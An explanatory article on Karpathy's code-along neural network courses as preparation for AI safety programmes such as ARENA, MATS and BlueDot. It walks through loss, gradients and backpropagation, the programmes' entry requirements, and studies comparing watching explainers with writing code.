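# Learning neural networks by building them in code: Karpathy's courses as preparation for AI safety work

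## What code-along courses are and the ideas they assume

Neural networks are programs whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, and training is the procedure that tunes those numbers on examples. Most people who work with neural networks run this procedure by calling a library such as PyTorch, which hides it behind a few lines of code. In a code-along course, the learner writes the code that the library hides. The teacher starts from an empty file and builds a working network on screen, explaining each line, while the learner types the same program.

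The best-known course of this kind is "Neural Networks: Zero to Hero", a series of video lectures by Andrej Karpathy. Karpathy writes on his home page that he was a founding member of OpenAI, later directed AI at Tesla, and designed Stanford's first deep learning class. On the same page, he still refers technical learners to the series. Some people preparing for technical AI safety work take the course because research in that field often requires them to examine the inside of a network, alter it, or train a new one.

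The learner types the code, runs it after every few lines, and fixes it when it fails. In the first lecture, according to the chapter list on Class Central, Karpathy writes the code that computes gradients (explained below), fixes a bug that appears when one value feeds into several calculations, does the same calculation in PyTorch to compare, and only then builds a network and trains it by hand. Fixing mistakes matters more here than in most programming, because a network with a mistake in it will often run without any error message but predict worse than it should. The learner therefore needs some idea of what the right numbers look like.

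### One example: the next letter of a name

Lectures two to six all use the same toy problem, which is to generate new names that resemble those in a file of about 32,000 first names. Karpathy returned to it in 2026 for a very short program, described in *microgpt*. After training, the program printed "kamon", "vialan" and "keylen", along with some existing names such as "anna".

The program produces a name one letter at a time, so its task is to predict the next letter from the letters so far. The units a language model predicts are called tokens. Here there are 27: the 26 letters and a marker for the start or end of a name. The program refers to each token by an integer, whose size has no meaning. (Commercial models use tokens that cover several characters, which shortens the sequences they process.) The name "emma" gives the program five predictions to practise on: "e" after the start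 marker, "m" after "e", "m" after "em", "a" after "emm", and the end marker after "emma".

The simplest model for the task is a table of scores with 27 rows for the current token and 27 columns for the next one. To predict what follows an "m", the program takes the row for "m" and converts its 27 scores into probabilities that add up to one. The 729 scores are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If they start out random, the first names the model produces are gibberish.

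To improve the parameters, the program needs a measure of how bad the predictions are, called the loss. For a single prediction, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to "a" after "emm", the loss is 1.61. At a probability of 0.5 it would be 0.69, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero. The program averages the losses over all five predictions in "emma" to get one number for the name.

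A model that spreads its probability evenly over 27 tokens has a loss of about 3.3, so an untrained network should start near that figure. Karpathy's 2026 program gets down to around 2.37 after 1,000 rounds of training. This is equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of roughly 9% every time, compared with just under 4% for blind guessing. The improvement is less modest than it looks, because no model can reach zero on this task. After "emm", for example, the next letter may be an "a", as in "emma", or an "e", as in "emmett".

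The gradient determines which way the program moves each parameter. For each parameter, it is the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In Karpathy's illustration, a gradient of 4 means that raising a number by 0.001 raises the result by about 0.004. If the result is the loss, the program should lower the parameter to reduce it.

Backpropagation computes all the gradients in a single backward pass through the calculation. The alternative, changing each parameter slightly and running the model again, would be slow for 729 parameters and impractical for a billion. Backpropagation uses the chain rule from calculus, which multiplies rates of change along a path. In Karpathy's example, a car travels twice as fast as a bicycle, which travels four times as fast as a walking man, so the car travels eight times as fast as the man.

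These pieces fit together into a training step. The program picks a name, runs the model over its tokens, computes the loss, backpropagates, and then updates every parameter. In the plainest version of the update,

new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

where the learning rate is a small number that the programmer chooses. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a gradient of 4, the parameter falls by 0.04. (Karpathy's program uses a refinement, the Adam optimizer, which adjusts the size of the move for each parameter according to its recent gradients.) Then the program picks another name and repeats the step. Much larger language models go through the same cycle, with more text per step and far more steps.

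The table predicts each letter from only the one before it, so its predictions after the first and second "m" in "emma" are identical, although the right answers differ. A GPT (generative pre-trained transformer) predicts the next token from all the tokens before it, up to some maximum length. It does this using attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Karpathy suggests that at the second "m", a head might put a high weight on the earlier "e" and carry forward the information that it is a vowel. Attention is the only way information passes between positions in a GPT, since the rest of the network processes each position separately. Even a toy GPT needs more parameters than the table, but its loss, gradients and training step are the same as the table's. Karpathy's 2026 program has 4,192 parameters, while the largest GPT-2, which OpenAI released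 in 2019, has 1.6 billion.

### The Zero to Hero syllabus

The lectures move roughly from gradients to the table, then to larger networks and finally to a GPT. Karpathy lists eight of them on the course page, totaling 14 hours and 32 minutes.

| Lecture | Running time | What the learner writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Backpropagation | 2 h 25 min | An autograd engine (software that records a calculation and backpropagates through it), then a small network that uses it |
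| 2. Letter pairs | 1 h 57 min | The table model above, using PyTorch's tensors (arrays of numbers) |
| 3. Multilayer perceptron | 1 h 15 min | A network that predicts from several letters, with separate data for training and testing |
| 4. Activations and gradients | 1 h 55 min | Diagnostic plots of the network's internal numbers, and batch normalization, which keeps those numbers in a workable range |
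| 5. Manual backpropagation | 1 h 55 min | The gradients of that same network, without PyTorch's automatic version |
| 6. WaveNet | 56 min | A deeper network that combines letters in a tree, similar to a 2016 DeepMind design |
| 7. GPT | 1 h 56 min | A transformer that generates text |
| 8. Tokenizer | 2 h 13 min | The program that splits text into tokens for OpenAI's GPT models |

Unlike the other lectures, lecture five adds no new capability to the network. Students work out gradients by hand, though PyTorch could compute them in one line. Karpathy includes the lecture because he thinks people who have done this are better able to debug modern networks and invent new ones. It is also the lecture most like a problem sheet. Class Central lists its four exercises under *Building Makemore*, and the last combines the first three.

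Karpathy advises against starting at lecture seven, even though many learners come for GPTs, because it relies on the language-modelling framework and PyTorch basics taught in the earlier lectures. During the lecture, GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, suggests some of the code on screen while Karpathy types.

Karpathy lists solid Python programming and introductory mathematics, such as derivatives and the Gaussian distribution, as prerequisites. The first lecture assumes only basic Python and a vague memory of school calculus, but the stricter list is probably a better guide to the whole course. By lecture six, he describes the typical work as reading a lot of documentation, keeping track of the shapes of multidimensional tensors, and moving between notebooks and repository code, which is hard for someone still unsure of Python. His examples do not include linear algebra, but learners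 who have never multiplied a matrix by a vector will need to learn how along the way, because networks consist largely of such multiplications.

The course page, which ends with the word "ongoing", does not list the obvious next lecture, *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (124M)* (2024). In this four-hour video, published that June, Karpathy rebuilds the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and trains it overnight. It relies on the earlier lectures, and learners tend to treat it as part of the series. csdiy.wiki's *Neural Networks*, a self-study guide, may include it in its estimate of about 19 hours for the course, since the eight listed lectures and the video total roughly eighteen and a half.

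### Karpathy's teaching code

Alongside the videos, Karpathy has published a series of small programs with names so similar that newcomers easily confuse them. For the first four, the dates below are the days he created each repository, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The date for build-nanogpt is that of the GPT-2 video it accompanies. The programmer Simon Willison covered nanochat's release on his blog, and Karpathy dates microgpt on his own.

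| Date | Program | What it is for | Source of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2020 | micrograd | Showing backpropagation on single numbers | Ecosyste.ms |
| 17 August 2020 | minGPT | A minimal GPT in PyTorch, for reading and training | Ecosyste.ms |
| 9 June 2022 | makemore | Generating more items like those in a list, with models from letter pairs to a transformer | Ecosyste.ms |
| 28 December 2022 | nanoGPT | Training medium-sized GPTs quickly with little code | Ecosyste.ms |
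| June 2024 | build-nanogpt | Following the GPT-2 reproduction one change at a time | *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (124M)* |
| October 2025 | nanochat | Building a small ChatGPT, from tokenizer to chat page | Willison |
| 12 February 2026 | microgpt | Fitting the whole GPT algorithm into one short file | Karpathy |

Some of the programs are as small as Karpathy could make them. *micrograd* has about 100 lines for the engine and 50 for the network library, and microgpt is 200 lines of plain Python that use only the standard library. Others are less simple but can do practical work. Karpathy wrote nanoGPT because he thought minGPT had become too complicated, and the early *nanoGPT* (2023) consisted mainly of two files of about 300 lines each. nanochat goes furthest toward practical use. Its slogan at launch was "The best ChatGPT that $100 can buy", and *nanochat* runs on a machine with eight high-end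 Nvidia processors. Karpathy intends it as the final project of another course, LLM101n, from his company Eureka Labs.

For a learner, the main practical difference between the programs is whether they come with a lecture. Lecture one builds micrograd, lectures two to six build makemore, and lecture seven builds a simpler relative of nanoGPT. The GPT-2 video goes with build-nanogpt. The *build nanoGPT* notes explain that Karpathy kept every commit (saved change) small and clean, so that learners who get lost can step through the history and find where their own version went wrong. The other programs in the table have no lecture in the syllabus, but microgpt has a written guide, which makes it a good check after lecture seven. Someone who has followed the course should be able to read all 200 lines and say what each is for.

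### Other ways to learn the same material

Visual explainers show how a network works without asking the viewer to write code. The main one is 3Blue1Brown's animated video series *Neural Networks*, which covered networks, gradient descent and backpropagation in 2017 and added transformers and attention in 2024. *MicroGPT Visualized* uses diagrams and animations to explain the steps Karpathy took to build microgpt, so it falls somewhere between a visual explainer and a code-along. Top-down courses such as fast.ai reverse Karpathy's order, starting with a working application in a high-level library and covering the internals later. Some courses and books also have the learner build the model but rely less on a video to copy from. Stanford's CS336, "Language Modeling from Scratch", which ran again in spring 2026, according to Summify, sets substantial programming assignments, and Sebastian Raschka's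 book *Build a Large Language Model (From Scratch)* goes through building a GPT. Direct comparisons are scarce. One commenter in a Hacker News thread opened by suioir had tried books, Coursera, a university class and fast.ai, and rated Karpathy's series the best by far for building intuition, but allowed that his way of teaching might just suit them.

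## What safety programmes ask newcomers to know

How much of this material a learner needs depends on what they want to do next. Organisations that train people for AI safety work mostly state the level they expect, which ranges from explaining in plain words how a network learns to writing a GPT and experimenting on it. They leave the choice of course to the applicant, so they mention Karpathy less often than the popularity of his lectures might suggest. His first lecture, on micrograd, appears in one reading group's list of optional extras and in one guide for future interpretability researchers.

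### Reading groups and introductory courses

MIT AI Alignment, a student organisation, runs a reading group with an optional, self-paced preparation week called *Week 0*. The group has no formal prerequisites, and the organisers expect most participants to skip the week. After completing it, participants should be able to explain at a high level how training works and describe the basic architecture of a transformer. The organisers consider a solid understanding of six chapters of 3Blue1Brown's series, about two hours of video, "fully sufficient" for this.

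Karpathy's micrograd lecture is one of four further resources for people who want more depth. It lasts two and a half hours, longer than the main resource, and could not replace it. It more than covers the first objective but does not teach transformers.

BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses for people entering AI safety, asks for a similar level of knowledge. Its *Technical AI Safety* is a free 30-hour course of reading, writing and online discussion, taken over six days or six weeks. Participants need to know the basics of how developers train and fine-tune language models, what drives AI progress (data, algorithms and computing power), and that training works by gradient descent, the repeated small parameter updates described earlier. BlueDot considers its own two-hour AI Foundations course enough background. It also strongly recommends its AGI Strategy course for context on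 the wider AI safety landscape. The *Technical AI Safety* course page does not mention Karpathy.

Both organisations therefore suggest about two hours of preparation, compared with fourteen and a half for Karpathy's eight lectures. BlueDot's figure may be a little low for a complete beginner, because BlueDot aims its course at researchers, engineers and strong students who often know some machine learning already. But participants discuss interpretability research and don't have to do any, so a learner who plans to go no further can treat the coding as optional.

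### Coding bootcamps

Bootcamp participants spend much of the day writing code, so the organisers care more about programming. ML4Good, the less demanding of the two examples, runs free eight-day residential camps for about 20 people. Its technical track is for people with "some technical background". It also looks for applicants who have taken a first step into AI safety, such as a BlueDot or university course, events with a local student group, or extensive reading. Its call for the 2026 camps does not mention Karpathy.

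ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, expects more and publishes more about the people it admits. It is a bootcamp of four to five weeks at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office that several safety organisations share. It starts with an optional week on neural network fundamentals, followed by one on transformers and interpretability, one on reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards), one on evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves) and one on a project. On most days, participants work through coding exercises in pairs.

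The current round started on 5 October 2026. Applicants filled in a form, took a coding assessment and had an online interview. ARENA looked for people who cared about AI safety, could "code well in Python" and had some knowledge of linear algebra, calculus and probability. It planned to send accepted applicants about eight hours of reading and exercises a few weeks before the start, covering PyTorch, linear algebra and einops, a library for rearranging tensors. The call does not mention Karpathy either.

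An applicant could meet that description without having built a neural network. Karpathy's lectures would teach them PyTorch and give them practice in Python and a good reason to revise calculus, but they would have to study linear algebra separately. The lectures are also poor practice for a coding test, because someone typing along with a video seldom has to solve a problem from a blank file. Applicants take that test before they have any chance to show what they know about networks.

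Competition makes the real standard much higher than the stated one. For its eighth round, from 25 May to 26 June 2026, ARENA received 571 applications, up from about 370 for the seventh. Its report on the round gives both 30 and 35 as the number of offers, but 35 fits better because eight of the people selected could not attend and 27 started. Either way, ARENA accepted only about one applicant in 16 to 19. Of the 26 participants who finished, twelve held or were working towards doctorates, and eight already had work or research experience in AI safety.

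These participants did not think of themselves as experts in neural networks. Before the programme, they rated their own skills on a scale from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert):

| Skill | Average self-rating on arrival |
|---|---|
| Building a toy one-layer transformer from scratch | 6.6 |
| Neural network fundamentals | 5.7 |
| PyTorch | 4.3 |
| Mechanistic interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour from its internal weights and activations) | 3.7 |
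| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 |

The PyTorch rating is the most useful one for someone deciding how long to prepare. ARENA singles out Python in its admissions criteria, and people who had passed its coding test still rated themselves below the middle of the scale on PyTorch, the field's main library. ARENA seems willing to teach PyTorch to people who already program well.

Self-ratings are a rough measure. ARENA notes that skills varied widely within the group, and a significant minority said afterwards that they had underestimated themselves at the start. Ratings for interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations were also lower than the previous cohort's, which ARENA attributes to doctoral researchers from other fields being especially aware of what they did not know. ARENA describes itself as "not a true entry-level AI safety programme", and a beginner's self-rating of 4 out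 of 10 in PyTorch may reflect a different level of skill from a particle physicist's.

ARENA's fundamentals week covers much of what Karpathy teaches, including PyTorch, backpropagation and optimisation. It also covers convolutional networks, which are mainly used for images, and residual networks, which let information skip past layers. The current round adds two kinds of network that generate data. Karpathy stays with language throughout because he thinks most of what people learn there carries over to areas such as computer vision. ARENA lets participants skip the week only if it is confident that they know the material, and even then it recommends attending. Two people in the June cohort skipped the week.

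ARENA teaches the fundamentals itself and has participants build GPT-2 during the programme, so the reason to take Karpathy's course first is to make it easier to keep up. Several participants in the ARENA cohort found the interpretability week more intense than the rest, and some reported getting only about halfway through the intended material. Someone who has already built a GPT should have more time that week for the interpretability exercises, which are harder to get good help with at home. This is an inference from the timetable, and ARENA did not measure it.

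People who do not get a place can work through the same curriculum alone, using the materials ARENA has published. On its self-study page, ARENA invites learners to go at their own pace and find study partners in a Slack group. The June participants estimated that reaching the same standard by themselves would have taken 2.6 weeks for the fundamentals and 2.4 weeks for transformers and interpretability, or five weeks in total. Other learners may need longer, because the participants had been selected for the programme and had just been taught the material when they made their estimates.

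### Independent work in interpretability

Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, and Jess Smith give the most specific advice in *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*. They think people "wildly overestimate" the core skills the field requires, and they try to list only the necessary ones. For a rough grounding in machine learning, they recommend Karpathy's micrograd lecture as the "80/20", the small share of the effort that brings most of the benefit. They also rate fast.ai as a good introduction, but think it takes more work than this purpose needs.

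Their list has a good deal around that one video:

- **Linear algebra.** This is the part they want learners to understand deeply, including what a basis is, how to change it, and why a matrix is a map between vector spaces.
- **Probability and calculus.** The basics are enough. For backpropagation, the aim is to see that it is the chain rule for functions of many variables.
- **Python and NumPy.** Learners should try about the first third of a set of 100 exercises in NumPy, Python's standard array library, ideally using PyTorch instead.
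- **PyTorch.** The target is a linear regression (fitting a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent) that runs on a graphics processor. They also urge learners to use einops and a related PyTorch function, einsum, because mistakes in multiplying tensors are the main way beginners come to grief.
- **Transformers.** Learners write GPT-2 from scratch, using Nanda's video tutorials and a template notebook.

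The last item is the main test of a newcomer's knowledge. The notebook comes with tests that check each piece of the learner's code, and Nanda and Smith forbid copying and pasting. They think anyone who completes it basically understands the whole transformer architecture. That is generous, since a learner can follow a tutorial closely and still struggle to predict what happens when a component is removed. The notebook still works well as an entry requirement because it gives the learner a definite stopping point.

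This route skips most of Zero to Hero, going almost directly from the first lecture to a GPT, which Karpathy advises against. The disagreement probably comes from different goals. Karpathy wants learners to be able to build and train their own networks, while interpretability researchers spend much of their time on models that somebody else has trained, where understanding each component matters more than knowing how to fix a bad training run. Learners who skip the middle lectures need another source of PyTorch practice, and the NumPy exercises and the regression task are meant to provide it.

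Nanda and Smith's guide dates from around 2022, when the micrograd lecture was new, and a note at the top now recommends a later guide as a better starting point. The GPT-2 exercise remains relevant, and ARENA's interpretability week this autumn still includes building the model.

Nanda and Smith tell learners who have the basics to start on interpretability and pick up the remaining skills as they need them. For someone studying full time, about a month is a sensible limit on preparation, a little less than the five weeks that ARENA's participants estimated for material that includes a good deal of interpretability. A learner who spends longer, finishing every lecture, a second course and a textbook, still has no experience of running an experiment whose result isn't already known.

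### Mentored research programmes

Research fellowships select on a different basis, and their stated requirements can look light. MATS, a 10- to 12-week fellowship in Berkeley and London, places participants with established researchers. It mainly asks that applicants care strongly about AI safety and show either technical ability or promise as researchers. For the cohort starting in January 2027, it explicitly welcomed technical researchers with no machine learning experience if they could show strong reasoning and research potential.

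Admission is nonetheless about as hard as at ARENA: MATS selects 4–7% of applicants. Applicants complete a general application, take standardised assessments for certain tracks, and then choose streams, each with its own mentors and tests. Many technical streams set coding tests. An earlier version of MATS's advice gave Nanda's stream as a more demanding example, with a work test of about 12 hours of research. Someone who had only watched explainers could hardly begin such a test, and having built micrograd would not help much, because that doesn't involve looking inside a trained language model.

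For technical skills, MATS advises applicants to improve their machine learning and software engineering, practise coding challenges and consider bootcamps such as ARENA or ML4Good. The earlier version also had a short list of educational resources, which included BlueDot's course for newcomers and ARENA's curriculum for machine learning engineering but nothing by Karpathy.

LASR Labs, which runs a 13-week research programme, asked in an earlier call for machine learning engineering experience and strong quantitative skills. For winter 2027, it sets no specific experience requirements but expects successful applicants to have done some of the things on a list that includes research in a relevant area, work with language models, machine learning in industry, and a PhD in a field like computer science or physics. Past participants include undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and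 chemists who had never worked on AI safety.

Completing a code-along may help an applicant by showing initiative. A LASR call, reposted by the listings site Opportunity Desk, gives "self-teaching ML" as an example of the real steps towards the field that successful applicants are likely to have taken. It also lists having built something substantial that the applicant can point to. The repost is weak evidence for the exact wording, but the second item matches MATS's advice to publish blog posts and research findings. A finished copy of Karpathy's GPT is unlikely to impress a mentor who has seen many of them. The mentor would learn far more from an experiment that the applicant designed and ran on that GPT.

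Participants in Anthropic's fellowship developed and released a method for tracing a language model's computation. The method produces attribution graphs, which partially reveal the internal steps a model took to arrive at an output. Researchers can test a hypothesis about those steps by changing the model's internal values and observing how the output changes. This kind of work builds on the material in Nanda and Smith's list and goes beyond it.

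The table lists the depth of knowledge each kind of programme needs. For mentored research, it gives the depth needed for interpretability, since other streams differ.

| Kind of programme | Entry expectations | Depth in neural networks | Use of Karpathy's lectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual reading group or course (MIT, BlueDot Impact) | No formal prerequisites at MIT; basic knowledge of how language models are trained at BlueDot | Explain training in words, plus the parts of a transformer at MIT; about two hours of study | Optional; MIT lists the micrograd lecture as an extra |
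| Coding bootcamp (ML4Good, ARENA) | Some technical background at ML4Good; good Python, some mathematics and a coding assessment at ARENA | Some familiarity with networks and PyTorch helps; ARENA teaches both, and participants build GPT-2 there | Useful preparation that neither call mentions; practise Python problems and linear algebra as well |
| Mentored research (MATS, LASR Labs) | Evidence of research potential; coding or work tests in many MATS streams | Write GPT-2 from scratch, then run experiments on trained models | Micrograd lecture as a first step, on Nanda and Smith's advice; the learner's own experiments matter more |

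## Watching explainers and writing the code compared

MIT's reading group accepts two hours of animated video as preparation, while Nanda and Smith want future interpretability researchers to write a GPT. Both recommendations suit the people they address, but neither shows how much someone can do with an idea after watching an explainer, or how much more they can do after writing the code. Backpropagation is a good topic for comparing the two methods, because 3Blue1Brown and Karpathy both teach it at length to people new to it.

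### Backpropagation as a picture and as a program

3Blue1Brown has two chapters on backpropagation. The first gives an overview using a network that recognises hand-written digits, and the second covers the calculus. In Karpathy's micrograd lecture, the learner writes the code for backpropagation instead.

A single neuron can show what a learner might take away from watching an explainer and from writing the code. The neuron multiplies its input by a weight and adds a bias. With an input of 2, a weight of 3 and a bias of 1, it outputs 7. If the right answer is 5 and the loss is the squared difference, the loss is 4. The chain rule gives each parameter's gradient by multiplying two rates. The loss changes 2 × (7 − 5) = 4 times as fast as the output, and the output changes twice as fast as the weight because the input is 2, so the weight's gradient is 4 × 2 = 8. The output changes exactly as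 fast as the bias, so the bias's gradient is 4 × 1 = 4.

Someone who has followed both 3Blue1Brown chapters should be able to explain this calculation in words and predict that an input of 0 would make the weight's gradient 0, because changing the weight would then not affect the output. With the formulas in front of them, most could work out the two gradients on paper. So far, the learner who wrote micrograd has little advantage, except that they can check the answer by raising the weight to 3.001 and watching the loss rise from 4 to about 4.008.

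The two learners differ more once the network has several neurons. A neuron in an earlier layer usually feeds several neurons in the next one, and its gradient is the sum of the contributions from each path. If one path contributes 0.3 and another −0.5, the gradient is −0.2. A program that overwrites the stored contribution instead of adding to it keeps only the last one. If that is 0.3, training pushes the earlier weights in the wrong direction.

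3Blue1Brown's viewers have watched an animation of gradient contributions adding up and could state the rule. Few would think of it when a network trained badly, because nothing in the video went wrong. Karpathy's learners have written code that breaks this rule, seen the wrong gradient and fixed the bug.

| Task | After 3Blue1Brown's two chapters | After writing micrograd |
|---|---|---|
| Explain why gradients pass backwards through a network | Yes, usually with a clear mental picture | Yes, though perhaps more in terms of code than of the whole network |
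| Predict how a changed input or weight affects a gradient | In simple cases | In simple cases, and the learner can run the program to check |
| Compute gradients by hand | For a chain of single neurons, with the formulas to hand | For any small calculation on single numbers |
| Implement backpropagation | No | Yes with the video; without it, only after further practice |
| Debug it | Knows the rules that a faulty program breaks | Can test one gradient at a time and has fixed at least one real fault |

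The table's entries are judgements based on what each resource has the learner do, and the right-hand column assumes someone who understood the lecture as well as typing out its code. Micrograd handles only single numbers, and Karpathy leaves gradients for whole arrays to the fifth lecture, so someone who stops after the first could still struggle to write the gradient of a matrix multiplication.

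### What explainers do better

Watching explainers is much faster than writing the code. The 3Blue1Brown playlist that MIT recommends covers the attention mechanism in its last chapter. Karpathy's course has more than ten hours of video before the lecture on transformers, and a learner who types, pauses and fixes mistakes will take considerably longer than that. For someone who has to discuss a paper on language models next week, the course takes too long.

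Explainers also require no Python. A lawyer or policy researcher can follow an animation of a network learning, but would need weeks of programming study before micrograd made sense. Many of these people will never write a training loop, so they would drop a course that made them learn to code before explaining how networks learn.

Pictures also explain some ideas better than code does. Gradient descent can be pictured as a walk downhill on a surface whose height is the loss, and an animation can show the surface, the slope and the steps at once. A learner running code sees printed loss values, which are more precise but give little sense of why a large learning rate overshoots the bottom of a valley.

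Finally, an explainer can prepare someone to write the code. Much of the first hour of the micrograd lecture covers how to record a calculation, which can seem pointless to a learner who doesn't yet know that the program will later go through the record backwards. Half an hour of animation explains why the record is needed. This is a reason to watch an explainer first, but not to skip writing the code.

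Explainers leave things out to stay clear. Transformer Explainer, an interactive web page about GPT-2, treats layer normalisation (a relative of batch normalisation) and residual connections as auxiliary features, because machine learning instructors advised that these details could overwhelm beginners. The page shows them as small dots and lines, with short explanations for anyone who looks further. This is reasonable for its audience, but someone writing GPT-2 has to put every normalisation layer and residual connection in the right place, or the program will not match the original.

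### Experiments on animations and interactive explainers

Computer science teachers have used animations of algorithms for decades, for example to show a program sorting a list, and researchers have repeatedly tested whether students learn from them. In a number of early studies, the animations helped less than people had hoped. Those results were the starting point for *Rethinking the evaluation of algorithm animations as learning aids* (Kehoe, Stasko and Taylor, 2001).

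The best-known review of research on algorithm visualisation (AV) is a 2002 meta-study by Christopher Hundhausen, Sarah Douglas and John Stasko. According to lecture slides from Saarland University, it covered 24 experiments, more than 40% of which found no significant result. The reviewers concluded that "how students use AV technology, rather than what students see" had the greatest effect on learning. If that is right, giving viewers something to do with the graphics matters more than improving them.

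The review is a limited guide to 3Blue1Brown. It counts significant results, which doesn't show how large an effect is, and a small experiment can easily miss a real benefit. The animations were also much older than 3Blue1Brown's and came with different lessons. A later survey, *Algorithm Visualization*, still described the evidence as mixed, with some studies finding no significant difference and others finding that visualisations improved understanding. Students consistently liked them. Even so, these experiments are closer in subject to the question here than most research on lectures, because backpropagation is an algorithm.

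A more recent experiment used 3Blue1Brown's videos. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) built *Transformer Explainer*, the web page described above, and later compared it with two popular alternatives in a study for the CHI conference in April 2026. The page runs a small GPT-2, taken from Karpathy's nanoGPT, in the user's browser. Users write no code, but they can type their own text, follow it through the network and change settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of the next token is.

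The researchers recruited people online who were interested in generative AI but rated their own familiarity with it as low. They randomly assigned each person to the web page, a blog post about GPT-2 or 3Blue1Brown's transformer videos. They had cut material unrelated to text-generating transformers from the blog post and videos. Participants had up to 45 minutes to study, then took a closed-book quiz of seven multiple-choice questions on points that all three resources covered, such as why a transformer uses several attention heads. The final sample had 90 people, 30 in each group.

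The web page group answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, significantly more than either of the other groups. The video group did about as badly as the blog group, but rated their own understanding about as highly as the web page group did. One video viewer gave a rating of 4 out of 5 but said, "When I got to the quiz, I didn't really remember the details." Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth story may give viewers a sense of understanding that doesn't help them recall anything. Three participants said that quizzes or activities during the videos would have helped.

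The results by topic also fit the idea that activity mattered. The web page's users had their clearest advantages on the overall structure of a transformer and on how it turns scores into a choice of token, both of which they could explore on the page. They did comparatively poorly on the multilayer perceptron, the only topic without its own interactive element on the page.

The study has several limitations. The researchers were testing their own tool against other people's material. They excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, mostly to screen out inattentive people, and some of the checks differed between resources, so the remaining groups may be less comparable than random assignment would suggest. Participants took the quiz immediately, and it left out mathematical detail. A test a month later, or one that asked people to compute an attention score, might have given different results.

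The study also had no group that wrote code, so it doesn't show how a beginner would do on the same quiz after building a small transformer. With only 45 minutes, they would probably do badly, since most would still be setting up Python. The study supports interactive explainers over videos for a beginner's first 45 minutes, and it suggests that someone who feels ready after watching 3Blue1Brown once may not be.

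### Experiments on doing and watching

Research on ordinary courses compares the two activities more directly, though in other subjects. *Learning is Not a Spectator Sport* (Koedinger, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2015) studied a 12-week introductory psychology course that Georgia Tech ran online in 2013. Besides the lecture videos, students could sign up for extra materials from Carnegie Mellon, which mixed reading with exercises that gave hints and explained wrong answers. Of the 27,720 people who registered, 1,154 took the final exam, and 939 of those had signed up for the extra materials. Logs recorded how many videos these 939 students played, how many pages they read and how many exercises they started.

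Students who did more exercises scored much better on the weekly quizzes. The researchers used software that searches for the pattern of causes that best fits a set of data. It estimated that one extra standard deviation of exercises, a unit based on how much students vary, raised quiz scores by 0.44 standard deviations. The same increase in watching or reading raised them by about 0.065. Students spent an average of 21.6 hours on exercises and 25.0 hours on pages of text. The researchers had not yet worked out the time spent on video.

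The final exam results are more balanced. Koedinger and colleagues took the students in the top quarter for watching, for exercises or for both, and counted how many finished in the bottom and top quarters of the exam.

| Students in the top quarter for | Bottom quarter on quizzes | Top quarter on quizzes | Bottom quarter on final | Top quarter on final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching only | 46% | 5% | 38% | 15% |
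| Exercises only | 13% | 42% | 13% | 16% |
| Both | 2% | 52% | 0% | 31% |

Doing exercises was enough to keep students from doing badly on the final, but students who mainly did exercises were barely more likely to excel than those who mainly watched lectures. Students who did a lot of both were about twice as likely to excel as either group. The researchers suspect that the professor's exam included material that only the lectures covered. They got a similar result when they replaced watching with reading, so the benefit probably came from the explanations rather than from video. For someone learning neural networks, this is the best evidence for using an explainer and a code-along together.

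The main weakness of the study is that students chose how much to do. A keen or well-organised student does more exercises and also learns more in other ways, and the analysis cannot fully separate these effects. It accounted for scores on a test at the start of the course but did not measure motivation directly. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, presented the work as showing that active learning "actually causes students to learn more", but the paper itself describes data of this kind as a source of initial evidence that doesn't confirm a cause.

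The quizzes may also exaggerate the difference. Their questions came from the same bank as the Carnegie Mellon materials, so students who did many exercises had in effect practised for the quiz. This matters less if the practice resembles what the learner eventually needs to do. Someone who has to write GPT-2 to get through a course benefits from practice at writing networks, even if a fair part of the benefit is familiarity with the format.

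Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) avoided self-selection by assigning students to classes at random. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* reports the same experiment in two introductory physics courses at Harvard, with 149 students in total. In week 12, half of each course had a polished lecture on static equilibrium, the physics of objects at rest, while the other half had an active class on it. The groups swapped for the next class, on fluids. Both kinds of class used the same handouts, slides and solutions. In the active version, small groups tried each problem while the instructor went round the room offering help, and then the instructor explained it.

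After the active classes, students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on a multiple-choice test, yet rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. In follow-up interviews, 15 of 17 students described the active classes as disjointed, and all but one found the lectures more enjoyable and easier to follow. Deslauriers and colleagues think that novices are bad at judging their own knowledge, that a fluent speaker makes a subject seem easier than it is, and that students take the effort of working on a hard problem as a sign that they aren't learning.

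This result is unlikely to be an accident of one topic or teacher, because each student took both kinds of class and whoever wrote the test had not seen the teaching material. It is less clear how much of it applies to someone learning alone with a laptop, because the active classes had classmates and an experienced instructor, who spent about half the time giving short explanations in response to students' work. A person learning alone has nobody to correct them when they misunderstand why a gradient is zero. The experiment also covered only two classes, with a test at the end of each, so it did not measure how much students remembered at the end of the year.

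Other studies disagree about whether students feel they learn less in active classes. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* agrees with the Harvard result: 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a lot, compared with 77% in classes with little. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial that also swapped its groups, medical students felt they learned more in the active sessions. They already had a degree and a year of medical school, which may have made them better at judging their own learning. If so, the Harvard result is a better guide to beginners in neural networks, though an experienced engineer learning a second field may be more like the medical students.

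These findings weaken the case for choosing a course by reputation. The Hacker News commenter who preferred Karpathy's series was describing how the learning felt, and 3Blue1Brown's admirers do the same. Both teachers are very fluent, and a fluent teacher would earn that praise whether or not viewers could later compute a gradient. But the feeling can change once students see results. Greg Kestin, one of the Harvard researchers, shows his students the data on the first day of class, according to Reuell's *Study shows students in 'active learning' classrooms learn more than they think* (2019).

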